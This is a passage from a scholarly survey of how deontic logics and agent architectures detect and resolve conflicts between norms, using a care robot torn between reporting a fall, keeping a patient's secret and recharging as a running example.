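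Neither reading gives the robot a duty to lock the ward or switch itself off. The conflict does not spread to unrelated norms, which is an advance on standard deontic logic. But neither reading settles what the robot should do about the fall. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe the cautious reading as a way to resolve conflicts, but it does so only in the sense that the remaining obligations are compatible. If the robot carries out its one remaining definite duty, it will return to its dock, and privacy will take priority by default.

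Each independent conflict between two norms doubles the number of maximal sets, so ten conflicts produce 1,024 sets. A cautious agent then has ten either-or duties, while a bold agent has twenty duties but can fulfil only ten of them.

Input/output logic does better than standard deontic logic if the home merely permits the robot to keep quiet. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish negative permission, which is the absence of a duty to the contrary, from positive permission, which derives from an explicitly given permission. Explicit permissions go into a set separate from G. With the privacy norm in that set, the other two norms output report and recharge, which is consistent with the facts. The robot then has a positive permission to keep quiet and a duty to report, without contradiction.

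### How the wording of a norm changes the result

Makinson and van der Torre acknowledged weaknesses in the consistency check, the most serious being that its result depends on how requirements are grouped into norms. They returned to the cottage example, this time with one norm that there be neither a fence nor a dog, and another that a cottage with a dog have both a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the check discards the whole first norm, and the owner must put up a fence and a sign.

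Suppose the author instead writes "no fence" and "no dog" as separate norms. The check still discards "no dog", but "no fence" is consistent with the facts and forms a maximal set by itself. Another maximal set requires the fence and the sign. On the cautious reading, the owner no longer has a definite duty to put up the fence or the sign, although the rules seem to require the same things as before.

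The care robot can lose its last clear instruction in the same way. If the managers combine two of its norms into one, "in the evening, keep any secret a patient asks you to keep, and recharge", the maximal sets are the reporting norm alone and the combined norm alone. Only one of the two outputs now includes recharging, so on the cautious reading the robot doesn't have to recharge. Neither the patient nor the nurse would accept how the managers worded the norms as a reason for this.

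People sometimes issue requirements as a package and mean them to apply only together. Someone who orders a bicycle frame and two wheels may not want the wheels without the frame, and in that case the logic ought to respect the wording. But whoever wrote a care home's rules has probably not considered whether grouping them matters, and a formalism that attaches such consequences to wording needs to warn its users. Makinson and van der Torre considered splitting every compound norm automatically, and remarked that this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Splitting would restore the robot's duty to recharge, but it removes the clear verdict in the cottage example.

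### Checking a rule book in advance

Before the robot starts work, its designer would want to know whether its norms can conflict. Pigozzi and van der Torre ask when a set of norms is coherent, and find no definition without problems. A weak test requires only that the output be consistent in at least one situation. This resembles Ruth Barcan Marcus's definition of consistency and is just as easy to satisfy.

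Requiring consistent output in every situation is too strict, since almost any two norms might conflict in some circumstances. For example, promising to finish a paper today and promising to visit a friend are both reasonable, but there may not be time for both. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore consider testing only the conditions that appear in the norms, on the ground that whoever wrote the norms must have foreseen those. Testing "fall", "request" and "evening" one at a time finds no conflict in the care robot's norms. A further refinement also tests combinations of conditions, but it still finds no conflict if the designer looks only at the output, because "report" and "do not disclose" contradict each other only under the added assumption that reporting discloses.

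The designer can add that fact and also require the output to be consistent with the input. Every violation then makes the norms incoherent, since a violation is by definition a fact that contradicts what ought to be. In an example from Pigozzi and van der Torre, who leave the problem open, Adam's disobedience would mean that God had given faulty commands. For the care home, a check before deployment needs a list of likely situations and a list of facts about the domain, neither of which the logic supplies.

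### Norms as possible worlds

By 2013, input/output logic had entered the mainstream of deontic logic, according to Gabbay and colleagues. Braga and colleagues agreed with its starting point, that norms have no truth value, but represented norms differently. Inspired by Hans Kelsen, who saw the law as a collection of individual norms, they used intuitionistic hybrid logic.

Hybrid logic extends modal logic with names for single possible worlds. Braga and colleagues assign each norm such a name, which refers to a world where the agents behave as the norm requires. They call the norm "upheld" in that world rather than true. They wanted an order of precedence among norms, so they chose the intuitionistic version of the logic, whose models come with an ordering of states. A complete model has one layer for the norms and their ordering, and another for the states of the multi-agent system and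 the actions by which agents move it from one state to the next.

Their main example is a run of the Contract Net protocol in which one agent refuses to bid. The model has a world for each of the three norms, on bidding, making an award and withholding it, and further worlds for combinations of them. The norm against making an award holds at a world where the bidding has failed. The world for all three norms combined is at the bottom of the ordering, and the statement that all agents bid does not hold there. In standard deontic logic, the refusal made the entire theory inconsistent. Here it affects only what holds at particular worlds, so a designer can represent the violation and the norm that responds to it in the same model.

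The paper then applies the same method to Hill's taxonomy of conflicts, which includes contradictions between two duties, collisions, which typically involve a permission, and competitions between norms from different normative systems, such as a state's law and a church's. Braga and colleagues treat a contradiction like the Contract Net case. To illustrate a collision, they add a permission not to bid and give it two worlds, one in which an agent uses the permission and one in which it does not. The duty to bid is compatible with the unused permission. Combining the duty with the used permission gives a world that satisfies only a contradiction, so no behaviour of the agents can realise it. Unlike standard deontic logic, the model shows that the clash depends on whether an agent uses the permission.

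Braga and colleagues leave competition aside because they consider only one normative system at a time. This is a considerable gap for multi-agent systems, since agents from different makers or organisations often bring their own norms. They also leave automation to future work, so for now a person has to build each model by hand.

The proposal also does not determine which norm an agent should follow. It was meant to provide an order of precedence, but the order in its examples only relates combinations of norms to the norms they combine, and does not rank any single norm above another. A model of the care robot on the same pattern would provide the same information as the maximal sets: it would contain a world that upholds reporting and recharging, a world that upholds privacy and recharging, and no usable world that upholds all three.

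### How much of the charge these logics answer

Kasenberg and Scheutz's charge of normative explosion has not applied to input/output logic since 2001. They also object, correctly, that every remedy weakens some principle that seems self-evident, but the same is true of any logic that admits conflicts. The question is whether people can do without the weakened principle.

The cautious reading of input/output logic preserves axiom D, aggregation and inheritance for the obligations it yields, but it gives up the step from a norm whose condition is met to a duty. A patient has fallen and the home requires a report after a fall, yet on this reading reporting is not obligatory. Many people would find that step harder to give up than aggregation. Its loss is easier to accept for someone who regards the home's norms as prima facie duties, in W. D. Ross's sense, and expects a conflict to suspend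 them. The bold reading keeps the step for each of the robot's three norms but loses axiom D and aggregation.

Their complaint about certainty still applies. The designer must either list as a fact that the robot cannot both report in person and recharge, or omit it. If the robot has even a slim chance of getting back to its dock, omitting it is correct, and the logic then requires the robot to do both, as standard deontic logic did.

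A manager revising the home's rules does not need a verdict, because the maximal sets show which norms conflict on such an evening. But the robot needs a reason to prefer one maximal set to the other, such as a ranking of its norms.

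## Ranking the rules, from the 1990s on

### Three maxims from law

Lawyers have long used three maxims to choose between conflicting norms, and designers of multi-agent systems borrowed them. Under lex superior, the norm of the higher authority prevails, so a national statute overrides a town's by-law. Under lex posterior, the later norm prevails, because whoever issued it may have changed their mind. Under lex specialis, the more specific norm prevails, because a rule about ambulances is probably meant as an exception to a rule about vehicles. Most of the resolution methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed rank norms, and many base the ranking on one or more of these maxims.

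Suppose that a health ministry requires the care robot to report falls, and that the managers of the nursing home later added the privacy norm. Under lex superior the robot should report the fall, and under lex posterior it should stay silent. Lex specialis gives no answer if one compares the conditions of the two norms, since some patients fall without asking for privacy and others ask for privacy without having fallen. If one compares the behaviours they regulate, the reporting norm is more specific, because reporting a fall is one way of disclosing something.

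Because the maxims can disagree, they must be ranked too. García-Camino and colleagues accepted this in a 2007 system for nested activities. They order norms by date, by specificity and by "salience", a constant for how important a norm is. If one criterion isn't enough, they apply several in sequence, following a total order that the designer must set first. Three criteria allow six such orders, and the maxims do not determine which is right.

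Other authors limit when a maxim applies. According to Santos and colleagues, Şensoy and colleagues (2012) allow lex posterior only between norms of the same authority, because comparing dates across authorities may mislead. They allow lex specialis only within one organisation, and only if the more specific norm can count as an exception to the other. In the care robot's case, only lex superior applies, so the robot must report the fall. Between two authorities of equal rank, however, none of the three maxims would apply.

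Some systems rank norms by modality. Kagal and Finin's work on conversations between agents (2005, 2007) lets a designer state that positive policies such as permissions override negative ones such as prohibitions, or the reverse. The verdict can then depend on how a norm is worded. The home can express its privacy norm as a prohibition on disclosing or as an obligation to keep quiet, and the patient would not accept the choice of wording as a reason for telling the nurse.

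### Ranking roles and whole regulations

In *Solving Normative Conflicts by Merging Roles* (1995), Cholvy and Cuppens ranked the roles that an agent plays. Their example is a Christian soldier ordered to kill an enemy. As a Christian he ought not to kill his neighbour, but as a soldier he ought to kill the enemy. They assume that the norms of a single role never conflict, so a conflict can arise only when someone plays two roles at once. A "judgment of priorities" puts the roles in a total order, and every norm of the higher role prevails over every norm of the lower one. The soldier therefore ought to kill the enemy if his role as a soldier ranks higher.

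They allowed this judgment to differ between individuals, especially in moral dilemmas, or to follow from a hierarchy of roles. A pacifist and a general can therefore use the same logic and reach opposite verdicts, each based on a ranking that its user can state and defend. But ranking whole roles is crude. Suppose the soldier must be on parade at eight, and on the way he finds an injured man whom he must help as a Christian. If his role as a soldier ranks higher, he has to walk on, although someone could reasonably put military orders first in battle and the duty to help first on an ordinary morning.

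In 1998 Cholvy and Cuppens ranked whole regulations in a logic called FUSION. In their example, one regulation forbids diners to eat with their fingers and requires them to put their napkins on their laps, and another permits them to eat asparagus with their fingers. Whether diners may eat asparagus with their fingers depends on which regulation ranks higher. The asparagus regulation could be ranked higher because it is more specific, but the logic accepts a ranking made for any reason.

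FUSION can produce a contradiction even when the ranking is clear. In an example that Santos and colleagues reproduce, regulation 1 ranks above regulation 2:

1. Under regulation 1, a is obligatory or b is obligatory: O(a) ∨ O(b).
2. Under regulation 2, a is not obligatory and b is not obligatory: ¬O(a) and ¬O(b).
3. The merged regulation keeps O(a) ∨ O(b), because regulation 1 ranks higher.
4. It also keeps ¬O(a) and ¬O(b), because neither of them contradicts regulation 1 on its own.
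5. The three statements together are contradictory.

Cholvy and Cuppens's method is therefore reliable only for regulations that contain no such "or" statements.

In the original version of the care robot example, all three norms come from the same home and bind the robot in the same role. Neither method can help here, because both assume no conflicts within a role or a regulation. The managers could divide their rules into a safety code and a privacy code and rank the two codes, but it would be simpler to rank the norms themselves.

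### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic ranks individual rules. It builds on the defeasible logic that the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s. Guido Governatori and colleagues later adapted Nute's logic to contracts and legislation. A defeasible rule, written p ⇒ q, lets a reasoner conclude q from p unless a competing rule or an exception defeats it. A priority relation, written >, ranks one competing rule above another. It doesn't have to rank every pair of rules, because only rules with opposite conclusions compete.

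In a common version of the logic, a reasoner may conclude q if three conditions hold:

- At least one rule for q applies, which means that every part of its condition is a fact or an earlier conclusion.
- The facts do not establish the opposite of q.
- Every rule for the opposite either does not apply or is inferior to some rule for q that does apply.

Suppose that the managers rank reporting above privacy. The basic logic recognises a conflict only between opposite conclusions, so the designer has to write the duty to report as a duty to disclose:

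- r1: fall ⇒ O(disclose)
- r2: request ⇒ O(¬disclose)
- r3: evening ⇒ O(recharge)
- r1 > r2

On the evening of the fall, the proof runs as follows:

1. A patient has fallen, so r1 applies and supports O(disclose).
2. The patient has asked for privacy, so r2 applies and supports O(¬disclose).
3. r1 is superior to r2, so r1 defeats r2.
4. No other rule supports O(¬disclose), and the facts do not establish it, so the robot concludes O(disclose).
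5. r3 applies and no rule opposes it, so the robot also concludes O(recharge).

The robot now has a verdict, which the maximal sets of input/output logic did not provide, and it has no absurd duties such as locking the ward. Without the managers' ranking, the two rules would block each other, and only the duty to recharge would follow.

Such a deadlock raises the question of whether one can derive permissions from conflicting norms in these logics, which Governatori and Mullins ask in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*. If permission is just the absence of a contrary duty, the robot may disclose the fall and may also keep it secret. The nurse and the patient would both object, since each relies on a norm that was supposed to bind the robot. Governatori and Mullins also ask whether norms should be closed under logical implication, so that a duty to report implies a duty to disclose.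 The designer would then not have to reword the reporting norm, but a duty to post a letter would again imply a duty to post it or burn it.

Another problem is what happens to the losing norm. *Why defeasible deontic logic needs a multi preference semantics* (1995) distinguishes an obligation that a fact violates from one that another obligation overrides. Suppose the home also requires the robot to apologise whenever it violates its duty of silence. If a software fault makes the robot reveal a secret on an evening without a fall, the robot violates that duty and owes an apology. When r1 defeats r2, however, no duty of silence follows, so the robot has violated no duty and owes the patient nothing. Bernard Williams would have said that the robot still has its duty to the patient.

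The 1995 paper's semantics distinguishes the two cases using more than one ordering, one of which ranks situations by how ideal they are. Van Berkel and Straßer go further by treating exceptions, contrary-to-duty norms and dilemmas in one calculus, which represents conflicts as arguments that attack one another.

### Priorities that depend on the case

A fixed ranking fails when the right order depends on the case. Privacy may reasonably outrank reporting a bruise, but not reporting a broken hip. The managers can split the reporting norm in two and rank serious injuries first, privacy second and minor injuries third. They would have to split it again for patients who take blood thinners, for whom a bruise may be dangerous, and again for patients too confused to know what they are asking.

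In their work on electronic contracts, published in 2009 and 2011, Giannikis and Daskalopulu had the agent derive its priorities from the circumstances. They wrote both norms and priorities as default rules. The agent computes extensions to see which conflicts a contract could lead to, then uses the priorities to select the extensions it prefers. The priorities can come from the three maxims, domain-specific criteria or the agent's assumptions.

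In the care home, one default rule might rank reporting above privacy if the injury is serious, and another might rank privacy above reporting if it is minor. A robot that sees only a bruise prefers the extension in which it keeps quiet. If the robot then finds that the patient cannot stand, the injury counts as serious, so the robot withdraws the earlier priority and reports the fall.

This handles the bruise and the hip correctly, but rules about priorities can conflict like any other rules. A third rule might put reporting first for anyone who takes blood thinners. If such a patient has only a bruise, one priority rule puts silence first and another puts reporting first, so there are two extensions again. The designer then needs priorities among the priority rules. One or two such levels may be enough in practice, but nothing guarantees that the conflicts end there.

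The early sections of *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) take the opposite approach. The designer selects a conflict-free set of the most important and relevant norms and drops the others before the agent starts work. The agent needs no normative reasoning while running, which saves computing resources. But a care robot whose designer had dropped the privacy norm would keep nothing private, even on evenings when nobody fell. Later in the paper, agents can also ignore a norm temporarily, which would avoid this problem.

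A ranking of norms also leaves out probability. Suppose again that the robot has to drive to the nurses' station and that its battery may not last for the trip back. If reporting outranks recharging, the robot must go whether its chance of getting back is 95 per cent or 5 per cent. If recharging outranks reporting, even a very small risk could keep it in its dock. Kasenberg and Scheutz's complaint about certainty therefore also applies to priorities. Numerical weights can account for the odds, but someone has to justify the numbers.

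### Ties, gaps and the number of pairs

Many rankings are incomplete. In a 2008 system by Oren and colleagues, each agent ranks the people and groups who impose norms on it, such as a boss who requires an employee to write a paper. The ranking may leave some of them incomparable. The agent draws a graph in which each norm is a point and each conflict between two norms is a line, and removes the lines that its preferences settle. If conflicts remain, it drops norms by one of three methods:

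- It picks conflicts at random and drops one norm from each until none remain.
- It keeps the largest set of norms that do not conflict.
- It treats conflicts as attacks between norms and keeps a largest set that can defend itself, meaning that whenever an outside norm attacks a member, some member attacks that norm in return.

If the care robot's norms are tied, the random method amounts to tossing a coin. The second method finds two sets of equal size, one with reporting and recharging and the other with privacy and recharging, so the tie remains. The third method doesn't break it either, because reporting and privacy attack each other and each set can defend itself. If the managers had written the reporting norm as two norms, one to tell the nurse and one to record the fall in the ward's log, the second method would favour reporting by three norms to two, even though the home's requirements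 would be the same.

A total ranking prevents ties, but it requires many judgments. Fifty norms form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Arranging the norms in a single list orders every pair, including pairs that nobody has thought about. If the right order differs between ten kinds of situation, the designer has up to 12,250 judgments to get right.

Defeasible logic reduces the work, because the designer ranks only the rules that can conflict. But she must first identify those rules, which for indirect conflicts requires the same domain knowledge as detection. A designer can also write priorities into the norms as exceptions. In a 2012 system by Boella and colleagues, the lower-priority norm applies only if the agent has no evidence that the distinctive conditions of the higher-priority norm hold. The care robot's privacy norm would then read "if a patient asks for privacy and there is no sign of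 a fall, do not disclose". With fifty norms, the lowest-ranked could need up to forty-nine such exceptions.

Ranking only the pairs that conflict also misses conflicts between three or more norms, such as when the robot has three errands but only enough battery for two. A complete ranking does better here because the robot can skip the lowest-ranked errand.

### The order puzzle

Even a complete and undisputed ranking may not determine what an agent should do. The standard illustration is the order puzzle, a name that Jörg Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, traces to Horty. In a military version, Corporal O'Reilly has received orders from three officers:

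- The Captain, who ranks lowest, wants the heating on during the winter.
- The Major wants the window shut during the winter.
- The Colonel, who ranks highest, wants the window open whenever the heating is on.

In *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) compare three procedures from the literature, which they call Greedy, Reduction and Optimization.

Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranked order whose condition holds, as long as it does not contradict anything already accepted:

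1. At first only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply. The Major ranks higher, so the window must be shut.
2. The Captain's order is compatible with this, so the heating must be on.
3. The Colonel's order now applies, but opening the window would contradict step 1, so the procedure skips it.

Reduction starts by guessing the result. It then treats every order whose condition holds in that guess as unconditional, applies Greedy to those orders, and accepts the guess if Greedy returns it:

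1. Guess that the heating is on and the window is open.
2. All three conditions hold in this guess, so the orders become "open the window", "shut the window" and "turn on the heating".
3. Greedy accepts the Colonel's order first, rejects the Major's and accepts the Captain's. This matches the guess.

A guess with the heating on and the window shut fails, because the same three orders again lead to an open window.

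Optimization selects the orders before it applies any of them:

1. Going down the ranks, keep each order that the corporal can obey together with those already kept. He can obey the Colonel and the Major together by leaving the heating off, but he cannot obey the Captain as well.
2. Apply Greedy to the two orders kept. The window must be shut, and no duty concerning the heating follows.

| Procedure | What the corporal must do | Whose order gives way |
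|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heating on, window shut | the Colonel's |
| Reduction | heating on, window open | the Major's |
| Optimization | window shut | the Captain's |

The procedures use the same orders and ranking, but each result violates a different officer's order. Liao and colleagues explain the difference between Greedy and Reduction by treating each derivation as an argument. The argument for opening the window has two steps: the Captain's order leads from winter to the heating, and the Colonel's leads from the heating to the window. The argument for shutting it has one step, which relies on the Major's order. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, the argument for opening the window loses because the Captain ranks below the Major. If the last step determines an argument's strength, it wins because the Colonel ranks above the Major. Liao and colleagues proved that,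 whenever the ranking is total, the weakest-step principle gives the same results as Greedy and the last-step principle gives the same results as Reduction.

Hansen illustrated the puzzle with a woman who goes to a party. Her mother, the most important person in her life, has told her not to drive if she drinks. Her best friend has told her to drive if she goes to the party, and an acquaintance has told her to have a drink with him if she goes. Hansen thought it clear that she must obey her mother and her friend, and therefore drive and turn down the drink. Only Optimization, which Liao and colleagues base on Hansen's work, gives this answer. Under Reduction, she drinks and does not drive. Under Greedy, she drinks and drives, which her mother told her not to do.

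Greedy therefore looks indefensible, at least when a higher-ranked norm depends on the result of a lower one. Choosing between Optimization and Reduction is harder. Suppose the care home has these norms, from lowest to highest: report a fall, recharge in the evening, and stay with the patient after reporting a fall. The patient's room has no charging dock. Under Optimization, the robot must recharge and has no duty to report the fall, because it can satisfy both higher norms only by not reporting. Under Reduction, it must report the fall and stay with the patient, which is surely what the managers wanted.

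The two cases have the same form, so no procedure that uses only the form and the ranking can give the better answer in both. They differ in the purpose of the highest-ranked norm. The mother wanted to prevent drinking combined with driving, so avoiding the drink serves her purpose. Avoiding the report defeats the managers' purpose, which was to have someone look after patients who fall. Hansen noticed a similar danger in a simpler case. If "if the police stop you, show your licence" is read as a demand to make the whole conditional true, a driver without a licence acquires a duty to keep the police from stopping him.

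### The 2024 calculus and the red herring

Olson and colleagues asked which of the maxims already follow from inheritance. Their Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus models what one person currently wants, given everything she has said so far. Each statement makes a behaviour obligatory, impermissible or optional under some condition, and has a timestamp. The calculus represents her statements separately from the norms a listener infers from them.

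Obligations extend to more general behaviours, so someone who must help cook must both cook and help. Prohibitions extend to more specific behaviours, so a ban on cooking is also a ban on cooking vegetables. Both extend to more specific conditions, so a rule for Mondays also applies on Monday mornings. Olson and colleagues write these steps as default rules that later statements can defeat. A later contrary statement defeats an obligation if it concerns the same behaviour or a more general one, and defeats a prohibition if it concerns the same behaviour or a more specific one.

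They then proved twelve theorems about pairs of statements. In one, a speaker first forbids someone to cook vegetables and later obliges her to help cook them. The second statement creates an exception, so she must help, but she is still forbidden to cook peppers. If the speaker reverses the order, the ban cancels the earlier duty completely. In every real conflict the theorems cover, the later statement wins, so lex posterior follows from the calculus and the designer does not have to add it.

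Olson and colleagues call lex specialis, the common strategy of letting the more specific norm prevail, a red herring. Suppose that someone must cook on Monday but may not cook vegetables in the morning. She can obey both norms by cooking something else. A duty to cook is not a duty to cook vegetables, since obligations do not pass down to more specific behaviours. The usual explanation is that the ban on vegetables prevails because it is more specific, but it appears to prevail only because the two norms never conflicted, whatever order they are stated in.

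This is convincing for such pairs, but lawyers also use lex specialis when a general norm and a specific one really do conflict. If the general ban on eating with one's fingers comes after the permission for asparagus, the calculus forbids eating asparagus with one's fingers too. Lex specialis would keep the exception regardless of the dates. In these cases Olson and colleagues prefer lex posterior to lex specialis, but they have not shown that lex specialis is redundant. Their preference makes sense for following one person who keeps changing her mind, but in a body of law, a later general statute may not be meant to repeal every earlier exception.

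For the care robot, the verdict depends on when the managers issued the norms. Reporting a fall is a specific way of disclosing something, so a later privacy norm cancels the duty to report, while a later reporting norm creates an exception to privacy. If the dates reflect a change in the managers' minds, the nurse and the patient could accept them as a reason. If they only reflect the order in which someone typed the rules, the verdict is arbitrary. If the managers issued both norms on the same day, each defeats the other where they overlap, and the robot gets no verdict about the fall.

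### Norms from separate institutions

None of the twelve theorems concerns lex superior, because the calculus covers only one set of norms at a time. Olson and colleagues leave merging norms from different people and institutions to future work, but norms in multi-agent systems commonly come from several sources. For example, the hospital that treats the care home's patients may require reports of falls, while the company that supplies the robot has promised the patients confidentiality. Each institution can rank its own norms, but neither has authority over the other.

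In work from 2013 and 2014, Li ranked institutions and revised the lower-ranked one's norms to fit those of the higher-ranked one. These institutions were independent but under common governance, so someone could set the ranking. The hospital and the company have no common authority. Courts face a similar difficulty when a case involves several countries, because each country has its own rules about whose law applies, and two countries can refer the same case back and forth.

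One alternative is to count sources. Cholvy and Garion (2004) proposed this for merging information when nobody knows which source is most reliable. The merged source includes whatever a majority of the sources support. There may be no majority with only two institutions, and with more, five small clubs could outvote a health ministry.

A ranking can also be wrong, so someone must be able to change it. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, argue that anyone who automates an institution's function must settle what happens when a person contests a decision, and how the complaint reaches somebody with the power to revise it. A priority relation determines which norm prevails, but not who may alter the relation. In a single care home, the managers can decide that. Between the hospital and the company, there may be nobody with the authority to decide it. Each agent then has to supply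 its own ranking, as in the 2008 system by Oren and colleagues, and two robots on the same ward could respond differently to the same fall.

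## Agents that settle conflicts in their own reasoning, 2001 to 2017

When no common authority can rank the norms, each agent has to decide for itself which ones to follow. From 2001 on, several research groups built this decision into the agent's reasoning, where a norm competes with other norms and with the agent's goals. Most started from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent by what it believes about the world, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. These commitments, called intentions, keep the agent from reconsidering everything whenever it notices something new.

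### A fixed order for each type of agent

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations to the model as a fourth component and listed fifteen kinds of conflict. Four arise within a single component, as when someone has a duty to be both honest and polite, but honesty would be impolite. The other eleven arise between components, as when someone ought to visit his mother-in-law at the weekend but has already planned to attend a conference.

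A fixed order of priority among an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires settles conflicts between them and defines the agent's type. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs is engaging in wishful thinking. An agent is social if its obligations override its desires, and selfish if the reverse is true. It is stable if its intentions override both its desires and its obligations. A stable agent that intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it should visit its mother still goes to the cinema, unless something makes it reconsider.

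Each component consists of rules of the form "if a, then w". Every rule has its own number, and lower numbers take precedence. In the simplest version, the agent builds a single extension using the procedure Liao and colleagues called Greedy. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override, and repeatedly applies the lowest-numbered rule whose condition holds, skipping any that would contradict the extension. Each time it adds a conclusion, it also adds everything that follows logically.

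The care robot's three norms are all obligations, so whether the robot is social or selfish makes no difference. The outcome depends on the order of the rules within the obligations component. If the reporting norm has a lower number than the privacy norm, the robot adds "report", concludes that it will disclose the fall, and can no longer apply the privacy norm. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, treat such a conflict as internal to the component and invisible from outside it. The architecture therefore always produces a decision, but when two obligations conflict, that decision is arbitrary unless someone can justify the numbers.

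The robot can also miss the conflict, depending on how its designer records that reporting a fall discloses it. Suppose the designer enters this as a belief rule, "if report, then disclose", and gives the privacy norm the lower number. The robot first adds "do not disclose", then applies the reporting norm because nothing in the extension rules out reporting. The belief rule would now contradict the extension, so the robot skips it and plans to report the fall without disclosing it. If the designer instead enters the implication report → disclose among the observations, "do not disclose" entails "do not report", and the robot does not report the fall.

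Because this version of BOID is Greedy, it would also have Hansen's partygoer drink and drive. Broersen and colleagues recognised that an agent should consider an action's effects before committing to it. They took an example from Dignum and colleagues, in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. Even if the task is trivial, Al will seem unreliable if he says nothing. Al should consider this duty when choosing between the tasks, but it arises only after he has decided not to do Bob's.

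The full version of BOID therefore builds several complete extensions, and a separate component selects one. Al has two extensions. In one he does Bob's task, and in the other he does Chris's task and tells Bob. Al can now compare whole outcomes, but the care robot still has the same two extensions as in Horty's default logic, and selecting one requires a reason to prefer it. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) describe a successor that is part of a project to make explicit an agent's reasons for prioritising its goals.

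### Checking plans against norms

Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman developed NoA, the Normative Agent architecture, from about 2003. NoA requires the designer to list the effects of every plan. When an agent has an obligation, it collects the plans that would fulfil that obligation and labels each as consistent or inconsistent with its norms. A plan is consistent if no norm forbids the plan's action or any of its effects, and if no effect undoes what another obligation requires. An obligation is strongly consistent if all its plans are consistent and weakly consistent if at least one is. If none is, the agent cannot fulfil the obligation without violating another norm.

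Suppose the patient has not asked for privacy this evening, and the care robot can report a fall either by sending a message from its charging dock or by driving to the nurses' station. Driving would undo what the recharging norm requires by taking the robot away from the dock, but sending a message would not. The duty to report is therefore weakly consistent, and the robot sends a message.

When the patient does ask for privacy, both plans fail the test because each lists disclosure among its effects, so NoA finds a conflict that comparing the names "report" and "disclose" would miss. Santos and colleagues class it among the methods that can detect indirect conflicts while the agents are running. But the test is applied to one plan at a time. If the robot has three errands and enough charge for only two, all three plans may pass because no single errand undoes another.

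The labels inform the agent's choice without removing any plan, so the agent can still knowingly violate a norm. If every plan is inconsistent, NoA can prefer the later norm or renegotiate the norms with their issuers. Preferring the later norm has the same weakness as lex posterior, the legal maxim it copies.

Renegotiation can remove the conflict. The home's managers could agree to turn the duty of privacy into a permission, and the robot could then report the fall without violating a norm. But renegotiation takes time, and until it ends the robot has no verdict on whether to report the fall.

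### Weighing the agent's own motives

In the ANA architecture (2012) and the NBDI architecture (2013), dos Santos Neto and colleagues had the agent choose between conflicting norms based on its goals. The agent estimates how obeying or breaking each norm would affect those goals, taking rewards and sanctions into account. When two norms conflict, it adds its motivation for obeying the first to its motivation for breaking the second, then repeats the calculation with the norms swapped. It follows the norm with the larger total.

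For example, suppose the nursing home fines a robot 5 points for failing to report a fall and 4 points for revealing a secret. Reporting a fall serves patients' health, and staying silent serves their trust. A robot from one maker values health at 6 points and trust at 3, while a robot from another maker values health at 1 point and trust at 7.

| Robot | Obey reporting, break privacy | Obey privacy, break reporting | Verdict |
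|---|---|---|---|
| First maker | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 | report |
| Second maker | 1 − 4 = −3 | 7 − 5 = 2 | keep quiet |

The two robots have the same norms, facts and fines, and differ only in their goals. In a nursing home, this makes the verdict arbitrary, because neither the patient nor the nurse would accept a maker's choice of goals as a reason. Weighing a fine against a profit is more defensible for a trading agent that represents its owner's interests. The home could influence the second robot by raising the fine for not reporting above 10 points. But to set the right fine, it would have to know each robot's goals, which agents in an open system may not reveal.

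Santos and colleagues classify both architectures as detecting only direct conflicts. The robot will therefore not detect the conflict between the two norms unless the designer rewrites the reporting norm as a duty to disclose.

In the n-BDI architecture, which Criado and colleagues developed around 2010, the agent looks for the most coherent set of attitudes, an idea that comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard. The agent assigns positive weights to pairs of beliefs, desires or norms that support each other, and negative weights to pairs that conflict. It then divides them into an accepted and a rejected group, keeping supporting pairs together and separating conflicting ones as far as it can. If the care robot believes that the patient hit his head, this belief supports the reporting norm and may lead the robot to accept it, even though nobody wrote a priority rule for head injuries. But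 the designer still has to choose the weights, and a small change in them can reverse the decision.

### Penalties over a whole plan

Comparing two norms in isolation can be misleading, because obeying one may have effects much later. Shams, De Vos and colleagues point out in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* that an agent has to consider the longer-term consequences of its choice. Their planner in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) does this by comparing complete plans.

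The planner extends STRIPS, a classic planning language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. Actions take time and can overlap. Each goal has a value, and each norm has a deadline and a penalty. The utility of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total penalty for the norms it violates:

Utility(plan) = Σ value(achieved goals) − Σ penalty(violated norms)

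The planner finds every plan with the highest utility, and the agent may carry out any of them. Shams and colleagues implemented the planner in answer set programming, where a programmer describes a problem and a solver finds the solutions. They proved that the solver's answers correspond exactly to the solutions of the planning problem.

Their example is a software agent that advises a rescue team after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 points and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. Another requires the team to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting poison in it, with a penalty of 10.

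With these numbers, the planner can recommend supplying the hospital with poisoned water. Suppose the agent detects poison before the hospital opens, and the hospital cannot open without water. If the team can organise the camp in any case, obeying the norm gives a utility of 18, and violating it gives 18 + 25 − 10 = 33, so the planner recommends violating it. People make the final decision in this scenario and would presumably refuse. With a penalty above 25, the planner would recommend stopping the water, but the method does not indicate what the penalty should be.

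The model also counts a goal as achieved if its conditions hold at a single moment. A hospital that had medics, water and medicine for one time unit would earn the full 25 points.

Shams and colleagues let conflicts affect a decision only through the penalties that the agent cannot avoid, and did not set out to detect or resolve conflicts directly. Their planner therefore handles conflicts between more than two norms better than the earlier methods do. If the care robot has three errands but only enough charge for two, the planner skips the errand with the lowest penalty, other things being equal.

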